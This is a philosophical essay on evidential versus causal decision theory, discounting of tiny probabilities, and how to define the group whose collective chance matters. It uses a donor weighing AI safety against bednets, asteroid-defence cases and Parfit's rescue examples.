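Shivani may be unsure which decision theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist in this position should usually follow evidential decision theory, even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be right. Their argument begins with a moral version of Newcomb's problem.

Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. A causal decision theorist takes both, because this saves one more life whatever is in Box B. An evidential decision theorist takes only Box B, because she calculates that this saves 9.9 lives on average, compared with 1.1 for taking both.

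Evidential decision theorists therefore see 8.8 lives at stake, and causal decision theorists see one. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1% in evidential and 99% in causal decision theory. If she weights the stakes by her credences, she gets 0.088 lives in favour of taking one box and 0.99 in favour of taking both. The evidential stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to reverse the result.

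Other people facing similar choices can provide that factor. If each is one percentage point more likely to take one box given that she does, 1,025 of them are enough, since 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 = 11.25. This is the same calculation as for the donors. The causal stakes don't change, because she has no effect on what those people choose. MacAskill and colleagues think the future may contain far more than 1,025 people who reason similarly. They cite an estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length.

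The argument requires her to hedge between decision theories, giving a theory more weight when it implies that more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues defend this hedging with a case in which the opaque box may contain a million doses of the cure and the other box contains a stick of gum. Even someone who leans towards causal decision theory may feel that she should leave the gum. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which participants were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher.

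If Shivani maximizes expected value, she doesn't need the Wager, since causal and evidential decision theory both favour the AI gift on Kosonen's figures. The Wager could matter if she ignores chances below one in a million. Suppose *d* is just above 0.1. Under causal decision theory, she should then buy bednets and save 2.5 lives. Under evidential decision theory, her giving to AI safety is evidence of about 10,000 such gifts in all. On Kosonen's estimate of 12 trillion future lives, those gifts would save about 12 million lives in expectation. If the money would otherwise have gone to bednets, it would have saved about 25,000 lives. The evidential stakes are still so much larger that even a tiny credence in evidential decision theory seems to be enough to favour the AI gift.

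But a discounter has to decide when to apply her threshold. If her credence in evidential decision theory is 10%, the probability that the theory is correct and the extra gifts prevent a catastrophe is only about 1 in 10 million, which she would ignore. The Wager helps her only if she applies the threshold within each theory before weighing the theories against each other, and she needs a reason to do it in that order.

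### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can refuse to hedge between decision theories and hold that people should follow the theory they find most credible. She can also point out that someone who is uncertain about decision theories should be uncertain about how to hedge between them, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge. They do not settle whether people ought to hedge, and argue only about what follows if they should.

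She can also deny that Shivani has any reason to treat her gift as a sign of what others will give. The other donors will give the same amount whether or not Shivani buys bednets. Evidence about them can help Shivani predict the total, as it helps a team reasoner who needs assurance, but she should use the same prediction for each of her options. On this view, giving to AI safety to make other gifts more likely makes no more sense than giving up smoking to avoid having the lesion.

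Opponents of the causal decision theorist will point out that she and her twin end up with $1,000 each when they could have had $1,000,000 each. She can answer that she would gladly have made a binding agreement to cooperate, but no such agreement exists when she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares use binding commitments to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box before the predictor made its prediction, but she wouldn't commit to not smoking. By that test, Shivani's case looks more like the lesion, because nobody is predicting her choice and a private commitment to give wouldn't lead any other donor to give.

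Some people might also tend to do the opposite of what Shivani does. MacAskill and colleagues reply that unless a person has reason to think she is unusual, she should expect more people to resemble her than to oppose her. This is reasonable, but it settles only the sign of the correlation, and Shivani also needs to know its size.

The reader who asked why a utilitarian should care about the group's probability finds evidential decision theory plausible, but is very sceptical that correlations matter enough unless we count agents across a large, perhaps infinite, multiverse. This reader also thinks it fairly likely that such a multiverse exists. The figures for Shivani support the scepticism, at least for anyone with a threshold of one in a million. She would be lucky to find 10,000 close counterparts among the donors on Earth, though a big enough universe would contain them.

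Suppose 10,000 people on other planets reason exactly as Shivani does, and each has an independent 1 in 10 billion chance of saving their own planet. If they all give, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million. With a trillion such people, about a hundred would succeed on average. But if their planets were also exact copies of the Earth, their gifts would all succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds would still be 1 in 10 billion. Shivani therefore needs counterparts who think as she does but whose circumstances differ.

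An infinite universe might contain infinitely many people who reason like the agent. MacAskill and colleagues show that comparing outcomes then requires further principles, since both options may lead to infinitely many saved lives. One principle that supports the Evidentialist's Wager is to compare the expected value of each act in larger and larger regions around the agent. This principle conflicts with the very plausible idea that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

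Even in a finite universe, successes on other planets would not protect the Earth. A discounter who refuses to pool different drivers' seatbelt decisions has the same reason not to pool gifts that protect separate planets.

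## Which people belong to the group

Shivani can count donors on other planets only if they belong to her group, and nothing so far determines who does. A collective success probability is the chance that particular people will achieve a particular outcome. Kosonen describes these people in more than one way. In her thesis they are Shivani and "all the other agents". In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she gives the example of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use their money and careers to do as much good as they can.

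### Shivani's possible groups

The table applies Kosonen's figures to four groups that Shivani could claim to belong to, assuming that donors spread the $1 billion for AI safety evenly over twenty years.

| Group | What they are trying to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| This year's donors to AI safety | Prevent an AI catastrophe | 1 in 2 million |
| All twenty years' donors to AI safety | Prevent an AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
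| Everyone who funds AI safety, pandemic prevention or asteroid detection | Prevent any of the three catastrophes | about 1 in 96,000 |
| All altruists, past and future | Do some good | almost certain |

If Shivani ignores chances below one in a million, she would dismiss her gift only in the first row of the table. But the last row gives her no reason to fund AI safety, because the altruists' success there includes saving lives with bednets, which has nothing to do with AI safety.

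The third row has a similar fault. Asteroid donors have only about a 3 in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe by themselves. They pass the threshold by joining the AI donors, who supply nearly all of the group's chance. Someone who spent $10,000 on lucky charms against asteroids could also pass it by joining the AI donors. A rule that excludes everyone who adds less than a 1 in a million chance would remove the asteroid donors, but it would also remove Shivani, whose own gift adds only 1 in 10 billion.

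Leaving past donors out of the group creates a different problem, although it seems sensible because nobody can change what they gave. Donors in the twentieth year who look only ahead have a 1 in 2 million chance, so they ignore it and give nothing. Donors in the nineteenth year can predict this. Their own chance is then also 1 in 2 million, so they give nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first year. The programme never starts, although it would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Donors can avoid this by counting gifts from earlier years, but then they have to let money already spent affect whether they spend more.

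### Intentions, reasoning and problems

Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems would count as agents, and mentions two ways to decide. One is to count those engaged in a joint endeavour with the person choosing. She quotes Kutz, who thinks people act jointly when they intend to contribute to a collective end. The other comes from evidential decision theory, and counts others in proportion to how similar they are to the person choosing. One could also count everyone who faces the same problem.

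| Criterion | Strangers who could fund AI safety | Future generations | Distant aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intention | Those who intend to contribute | Those who take up the project | None |
| Similar reasoning | Those who reason as Shivani does | Those who reason as Shivani does | Those who reason as Shivani does |
| Same problem | All of them, even if they never give | All who live while the risk lasts | None, unless a similar problem is enough |

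Shared intention fits colleagues and committed donors, but it can leave out people whose help matters. Suppose only twelve systems could stop an asteroid, six in each of two hostile countries, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The operators in one country don't regard those in the other as partners. Each country's six systems together have a chance of about 6 in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so discounters in both countries don't take part. All twelve together have a chance of about 12 in 10 million, which is above it.

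If an operator's group consists of everyone who reasons similarly to her, it leaves out neighbours who would launch for their own reasons and includes aliens she can never help. This makes sense if she treats her choice as evidence of what others will do, but less sense if she wants to know who can help save the Earth.

Counting everyone who faces the same problem works best in Asteroid, because it includes all the people whose systems could stop that asteroid. But this approach needs a criterion for when two problems are the same. Kosonen leaves open whether the others must be trying to stop a particular asteroid or need only face similarly small probabilities, even in very different contexts. If similar probabilities are enough, a donor to AI safety might belong to the same group as someone deciding whether to wear a seatbelt.

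### A googolplex of people and one mugger

Adding members to a group doesn't always raise its chance of success. In Kosonen's version of the mugger case, a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of people pay the mugger, but together they have no better chance than one person would, because they all depend on the same magical powers. If their chances were independent and the combined chance were high enough, Collective Difference-Making would require people not to ignore those chances.

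That is awkward for a discounter who adopted the principle so that she could refuse muggers. If 30 million muggers each had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of being genuine, she would have to take her own mugger seriously because of the others.

She can reply that the muggers' chances aren't fully independent, since none of them can keep his promise unless magic is possible. Let *s* be the probability that an assumption everyone relies on is true, and let *q* be each attempt's chance of success if it is. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

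*s* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ].

This never exceeds *s*, however many people try. A discounter who thinks magic is less likely than her threshold can therefore ignore any number of muggers.

The same limit applies to work on existential risk, but a shared assumption keeps the group below the threshold of one in a million only if the assumption is itself very unlikely. Suppose all 30 million systems in Asteroid rely on the same theory of how to deflect asteroids, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success if the theory is true. If the theory is as likely to be true as false, the group's chance falls from 95% to about 48%, still far above the threshold. If the theory has only a 1 in 2 million chance of being true, the group can't reach the threshold even with a billion more systems.

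This limit applies to real asteroid detection. On Kosonen's figures, the chance that a large asteroid kills everyone this century is 1 in 15 billion, so the chance that people alive today prevent such a catastrophe can't be higher, however much they spend.

Including future generations in the group could change the result, because each century brings a new chance of a collision. In one of Kosonen's examples, the Earth has another billion years before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If the risk stayed the same throughout, and nothing else killed everyone first, the total chance of extinction by asteroid would be about 1 in 1,500. If people in every century ran a search that removed 5% of that century's risk, the searches together would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of preventing extinction. A discounter with a threshold of one in a million should therefore pay for telescopes if her group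 includes people who will live millions of years from now, but not if it includes only her contemporaries. If each generation counts only its contemporaries, none will search. Kosonen warns about this kind of Each-We Dilemma with future generations.

### One asteroid for each planet

It may seem strange that what people do millions of years from now should affect whether to buy a telescope today. A principle called Separability rules out dependence of this kind where the distant events are beyond our influence. To state it, divide the world into a near part, which our choices might affect, and a far part, such as a distant galaxy, which they can't. Let *X* and *Y* be two prospects for the near part, *Z* a prospect for the far part, and *X* ⊕ *Z* the combination of *X* and *Z*. Separability then holds that

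*X* is better than *Y* if and only if *X* ⊕ *Z* is better than *Y* ⊕ *Z*.

A matching clause covers comparisons between far prospects.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson explains the appeal of such principles with an old objection to the view that a world is better the higher its average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to create another person can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. That seems absurd, since nothing we do now affects them.

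Kosonen acknowledges that Collective Difference-Making violates Separability, because it requires an operator to launch if enough others face the same choice but not if she faces it alone. The violation isn't very troubling in the original Asteroid case, where the other operators are protecting the same planet. It is harder to accept in Asteroid 2, where many planets each face a different asteroid and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success and a small downside.

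Suppose there are 30 million planets with 8 billion inhabitants each, and every system has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of stopping its asteroid. If all the operators launch, there is about a 95% chance that at least one planet will survive, and on average three will. But if each operator is a discounter who considers only her own planet, nobody launches and everyone almost certainly dies.

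The operators avoid this if they count all the planets together, but then what each operator should do depends on strangers she can't affect. With a threshold of one in a million, an operator on Earth should launch if ten other planets are in danger, but not if only nine are. Suppose she is about to launch when she learns that one of the ten other planets never existed. Her system is exactly as likely to save the Earth as before, and just as many people on Earth will die if it fails, but she should no longer launch.

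An expected-value maximizer has neither problem. Her launch is worth 800 lives in expectation no matter how many other planets there are, because their systems can't save the Earth.

A discounter could stick with the smaller group and treat each planet's survival as a separate matter, as she might treat different drivers' seatbelts. But a driver who accepts a 2 in a billion risk is usually thinking of her own safety, whereas the operators are impartial and care about every planet. It is therefore harder for them to treat the loss of all 30 million as none of their concern.

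Kosonen describes this as a trade-off. Someone who considers fewer people's choices will more often face Each-We Dilemmas with those she leaves out, but if she considers more people's choices, she will violate Separability more often.

### Whether rival theories can keep Separability

This violation counts less against Collective Difference-Making if rival theories must also violate Separability. Russell (2023) shows in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, a widely accepted principle of decision theory. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level.

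The simplest version of the proof assumes that only the number of happy lives matters. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads.

1. Lottery *W* creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). By Stochastic Dominance, *W* is better than either of them.
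2. By Separability, *W* here with *W* in a distant galaxy is better than *X* here with *W* there, which is better than *X* here with *Y* there.
3. Now let an extra coin help decide the results of *X* and *Y*. If it lands heads, *X* creates 1 life and *Y* creates twice as many lives as *W*, minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Both lotteries still have the probabilities in step 1.
4. However the coins land, *X* and *Y* together create exactly twice as many lives as *W*. So *X* here with *Y* there always has the same total as *W* in both places, and can't be worse.

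Russell also proves the result from the weaker assumption that one can always compensate for making one part of the world worse by making the other part sufficiently better. He concludes that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about Separability, even though they are strong.

This gives Collective Difference-Making only a partial defence. The lotteries in the proof are correlated, and Wilkinson proposes a weaker principle that applies only when the far prospect is probabilistically independent of the near ones. As far as he can tell, this principle is compatible with Stochastic Dominance and with fanatical verdicts, so an expected-value maximizer may be able to keep it. But someone who counts the planets together in Asteroid 2 can't keep the principle, because the distant systems succeed or fail independently of hers and still affect whether she should launch.

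Wilkinson shows that the weaker principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply that a tiny enough chance of a great enough good can always be better than a modest good for certain. A discounter who rejects that conclusion has to give up one of the two principles, whichever people she includes in the group.

### How many others are there?

To count everyone in Asteroid 2, an operator needs some idea of how many planets are in danger. Suppose she thinks the Earth is probably the only one but gives some credence to there being 30 million. She should launch if that credence is one in a million, because the chance that at least one planet survives when all the operators launch is then just above one in a million, but she should stay at home if it is one in 10 million. Her choice therefore depends on a more precise judgement about the number of inhabited planets than anyone can make.

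Kosonen points out that many other theories also require people to estimate things they know almost nothing about, though she thinks the problem may be more serious for Collective Difference-Making. An expected-value maximizer can know just as little about the other planets, but how many there are doesn't affect her choice in Asteroid 2.

The group's members may also disagree about the probabilities. If half of the AI donors think their programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and the other half think it has a 1 in 10 million chance, only the first figure is above a threshold of 1 in a million. A foundation can adopt a procedure for combining its trustees' estimates, but these donors have none. Kosonen leaves open what they should do.

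### When the group includes everyone

The members of any group that excludes someone might face an Each-We Dilemma with that person, which is some reason to include everyone. Even if Rio and Renzo cared only about the risk in the difference they made together, two such pairs could still fail in the way that the two men did. Greaves and colleagues suspect that widening the group leads back to ordinary benevolence, a preference for whatever makes the world better, but they don't work out how.

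The difference that everyone makes together is the value of the world minus the value it would have had if nobody had done anything. If that second value is a known, fixed amount, subtracting it doesn't affect risk, so the group's difference has the same risks as the value of the world.

If it is uncertain, the two concerns can still conflict. Greaves and colleagues describe a choice in which a coin toss affects how good the world will be. The table gives the world's total value, where *x* is a small positive amount.

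| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands, while Option B adds either nothing or slightly more than 20. Someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make will choose A if the excess over 20 is small enough. But each option has a 50% chance of producing a world worth 10 and a 50% chance of producing a better one, which is worth slightly more under B. B is therefore better by Stochastic Dominance. Greaves and colleagues present this as one agent's choice, but all of humanity acting together could make the same mistake.

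To make it, they would have to care about how the world compares with one in which nobody had ever done anything. It is hard to say what that world would be like, or why anyone should measure success against it. If people instead care only about how good the world turns out to be, they will choose B and no longer need to decide who belongs to the group.

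## What the group's chance implies for one person's choice

Suppose Shivani settles on a group of 100,000 donors whose 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe exceeds her threshold. She still has to answer the weighing question, which is whether her own $10,000 would do more good added to the group's donations than spent on bednets. She could get the answer badly wrong if she based it on either the group's chance or an equal share of what the group achieves.

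### A hundred trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising floodwater. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Ana could join three others on the platform, or she could go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place on the platform.

If all five people go to the platform, each one's equal share of the hundred lives saved is twenty. Parfit calls this way of counting the share-of-the-total view. As in Kagan's example of the five rescuers, it seems to justify the fifth person's joining, although the other four could save the hundred without her and ten other people die needlessly.

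The view can also lead her to leave when she should stay. In a second case, there is no fifth rescuer, and Ana could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is only twenty-five, so she leaves the platform and saves the fifty, and all hundred miners die.

Parfit shows that correcting the shares amounts to giving them up.

- In the first case, Ana's share is twenty, but by joining she cuts the shares of the other four from twenty-five to twenty. They lose twenty between them, so her corrected total is zero.
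- In the second case, her share is twenty-five, and by joining she raises the shares of the other three from zero to twenty-five. They gain seventy-five between them, so her corrected total is a hundred.

The corrected totals are the numbers of extra miners who live because she joins. Parfit therefore ignores each person's share and compares what would happen under each of her options.

### Counting the same lives thirty million times

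If everyone launches in Asteroid, the group saves about 7.6 billion lives in expectation, or about 253 per operator. But the expected number of lives that one launch adds falls from 800 if nobody else launches to about 40 if everyone else does. Suppose each launch is also as bad as losing 100 lives. An operator who counts an equal share of the lives saved will then launch regardless of what the others do, while one who counts only the lives her own launch adds will launch only if fewer than about 21 million others do.

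Crediting each operator with the whole result is far worse. She would then compare the whole group's benefit with her own costs alone, and would launch even if doing so were certain to kill a billion people. Thirty million credits of that size also add up to more than 200 quadrillion lives, when only 8 billion people exist.

Parfit's method can also produce credits that add up to more than the number of lives saved. When Ana and three others are all needed, it credits each of them with all hundred miners, a total of 400 lives. He accepts this because each saves the miners with the help of the others. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, considers an objection in which each of the four rescuers could instead save fifty people alone. They would save two hundred people by working separately, compared with a hundred together at the platform.

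If the four end up at the platform, the credits aren't the cause. If three people are already there, the fourth would save fifty lives by leaving but lose a hundred. If the other three have gone elsewhere, she would save nobody by going to the platform. Each calculation is correct, but the four can still settle on the worse plan, as Whiff and Poof can when neither pushes. Asking "What should we do?" helps them see that they should all go elsewhere, but they don't need that question to work out what one person adds once they know the others' plans.

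### Reasons in proportion to expected benefits

Most writers on collective action ask whether a person has enough reason to contribute when doing so requires a personal sacrifice. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think the more important question is how she should choose between collective projects. They argue that, other things being equal, the strength of her reason to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefits of her contribution. They apply this requirement to every account of collective action, including those based on virtue, fairness, participation or helping.

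In one example, a good candidate for governor has a commanding lead and plenty of volunteers, while good candidates for local office are in close races and short of help. Electing the governor would do more good than electing the local candidates. A volunteer who considered only the importance of each campaign and its chance of success would therefore join the campaign for governor, where she would probably make no difference.

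Another example concerns a worker who could help to organize a union on either the day shift or the night shift.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers needed | 3 | 4 |
| Other organizers | 3 if a childcare bill passes (50% chance), otherwise none | 3 if she persuades them (50% chance), otherwise none |
| Chance of success with her | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success without her | 50% | 0% |

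She should obviously choose the night shift. Nye and colleagues argue that Nefsky's account of helping, as they interpret it, gives her no reason to prefer that shift, because on either one she would be one of four organizers if the effort succeeded, and the effort might fail for lack of organizers. They think Nefsky should measure how much a contribution helps by its chance of making a difference.

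This brings marginal reasoning back, at least for weighing reasons. A voter can still say she votes because she has a 50% chance of helping the better candidate win. But if the strength of that reason depends on her chance of deciding the election, she will rank her options just as someone who maximizes expected value does.

A discounter could accept the requirement in these examples, where the chances are large, but deny that it applies to a chance of 1 in 10 billion. She would then need another way to weigh her gift. If she gives it no weight, it makes no difference that the group's chance passed the screening test. If she gives it the weight of a 1 in 100,000 chance, she counts the group's benefit as her own. Her remaining option is to use her marginal probability in full, even though she would have ignored it if the group's chance had been too small.

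Using one number for screening and another for weighing makes sense in an example that Parfit uses against ignoring small chances. Suppose that each day, every component in a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance of failing and causing a catastrophe. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, engineers should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. The combined risk is too high for them to ignore such failures, but how much they should spend on improving one component still depends on the risk from that component.

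### When the best plan sends someone to malaria work

Shivani's figures so far are based on the assumption that every dollar given to AI safety reduces the risk by the same amount. If a programme funds its best projects first, later gifts do less. Suppose the reduction in risk grows with the square root of the money spent, so that four times as much money achieves twice the reduction, and that $1 billion still reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. The table shows what the next $10,000 would then add. The last column uses Kosonen's estimate of 12 trillion future lives.

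| Already spent | Group's chance of success | What the next $10,000 adds | Expected lives saved among people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 billion | 4 | 6,000 |
| $100 million | about 1 in 316,000 | about 1 in 6.3 billion | about 1.3 | about 1,900 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 0.4 | 600 |

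From the first row to the last, the group's chance rises tenfold while the value of an additional gift falls to a tenth. A donor who judged her gift by the group's chance would therefore be most inclined to give to AI safety when her gift would do the least good there.

The same $10,000 would save 2.5 lives if she spent it on bednets. If the 100,000 donors count only people alive today, the best plan for their $1 billion is to spend about $26 million on AI safety and the rest on bednets. The AI programme then has about a 1 in 625,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which exceeds a threshold of one in a million, but more than 97% of the money goes to bednets. If they also count the future lives that Kosonen includes, AI safety remains the better use of money until it has removed the whole risk, which on these assumptions would take $10 trillion. The choice between the two plans depends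 on how fast returns diminish and how much future lives count, and the donors can't infer either from the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The donors must also decide who pays for what. Schulz (2023) argues in *So What's My Part?* that a collective duty usually doesn't settle this, because people can divide the work in different ways. In his example, a student climate society has a duty to organize a protest. One member gets permission from the authorities, another promotes the protest online, and a third paints a banner. Deriving each member's duty from the society's duty requires what Schulz calls a distributive scheme, and choosing one raises questions of fairness as well as efficiency.

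Careers are harder to divide than money, since each donor could give about $256 to AI safety and spend the rest on bednets. Suppose Shivani and a colleague, Omar, are the only candidates for one AI safety post, and whoever doesn't get it will work on malaria. Shivani would do 12 units of good in the post and 10 in malaria work. Omar would do 20 in the post and 5 in malaria work. The best plan puts Omar in the post and Shivani in malaria work, for a total of 30 units. If they swapped, the total would be 17. So Shivani should work on malaria, even though she herself would do more good in the AI post. She would reach the same answer by asking what Omar would do if she took the post.

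A person's contribution is replaceable to the extent that someone else would make it if she didn't. Parfit imagines a person who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, and who knows that someone else will save the life if she doesn't. She should save the arm. But a replaceable contribution may still do some good by freeing the replacement to help elsewhere. If Ana takes the fifth rescuer's place on the platform and he then saves six people elsewhere, she has in effect saved six people, which is still fewer than the ten she herself could have saved.

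The same applies to donations. If a foundation would have funded an AI project had Shivani not done so, her gift frees $10,000 for the foundation to spend elsewhere. If it spends the money on bednets, she has in effect bought bednets. But if she and the foundation each wait for the other to pay, nobody funds the project. So before she chooses a job or a charity, she should find out how much support it already has, who would step in if she didn't, and what they would do otherwise. People who share their plans can answer these questions much more easily.

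### When others do less than their share

If few other donors give, Shivani's gift becomes more valuable if donations have diminishing returns, but it may become useless if the project needs a minimum budget. Neither fact settles how much she can be morally required to do.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person needn't sacrifice more for others than she would have to if everyone did their part. The richest billion people could pay for Kosonen's three programmes at about $252 each. If nothing but these programmes needed their help, Shivani would have no duty on Murphy's view to give more than $252, however few of the others paid. This would hold even though, on the square-root assumption, her money might then do ten times as much good as it would in a fully funded programme.

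Critics reply with rescue cases. Peter Singer, in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), imagines several adults beside a pond where an equal number of children are drowning. If some of the adults walk away, the others surely can't stop after saving one child each. Hooker's lifejacket case makes the same point against rule-consequentialism. A defender of Murphy might say that someone who stopped after doing her share would show appalling indifference, but that seems too weak a criticism of someone who leaves a child to drown. Murphy's limit is more plausible for problems that last for decades, where making up for everyone else could take over a person's life.

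Murphy's shares divide the burden of helping, not the credit for it as the share-of-the-total view does. Shivani could therefore accept that she has to give only $252 and still give it where it adds the most.

### The case for weighing by the group's result

What a group does together sometimes matters even when no member makes a difference. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes him worse off, but both clearly act wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, or right because it belongs to a set that together benefit them. If 21 million operators launch when 20 million are enough, they save the Earth together although none of them is necessary.

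Schulz thinks a person's duty to reduce their emissions plausibly derives from a collective duty to limit climate change. If so, people can't reject it just because their own emissions make no discernible difference. A defender of the group's standpoint could similarly argue that each operator's reason to launch comes from what the operators can achieve together.

It is hard to say how strong such a reason is. Five people on the platform together save a hundred miners, but Parfit thinks Ana should leave if she can save ten people elsewhere, so her part in the group's success can't be worth as much as ten lives. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports the philosopher Eggleston's objection that Parfit's appeal to sets of acts implies that mere participation can matter. This would conflict with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the idea that each person is credited with a share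 of the benefit. Parfit could perhaps avoid the conflict by using sets of acts mainly to explain who acted wrongly. Nye and colleagues similarly allow that taking part in causing something may affect how responsible people seem afterwards, but they think the chance of making a difference should guide the decision beforehand.

Parfit's principle for groups, which he later thought unnecessary, also depends on what additional acts would add. Under this principle, each member should act if the outcome would be best when all of them act, each knows this, and each believes that enough of the others will act. If a launch is as bad as losing 100 lives, the first condition fails, because the best plan has about 21 million launches. That plan saves a net 4.9 billion lives in expectation, compared with 4.6 billion if everyone launches. The principle therefore doesn't imply that all the operators should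 launch, although that would be far better than nobody launching.

Someone choosing for the whole group should use the group's chance. Suppose a government can order all 30 million systems to launch or none of them. It should compare 7.6 billion lives with the total losses from launching. Because it can't add or remove a single launch, it should give the order if the average launch is less bad than losing about 253 lives. An evidential decision theorist who is certain that everyone will choose as she does can reason in a similar way, as long as she also counts what all of them give up. Shivani, however, can only add or withhold one gift, so she should compare what that gift would add with the 2.5 lives from bednets.
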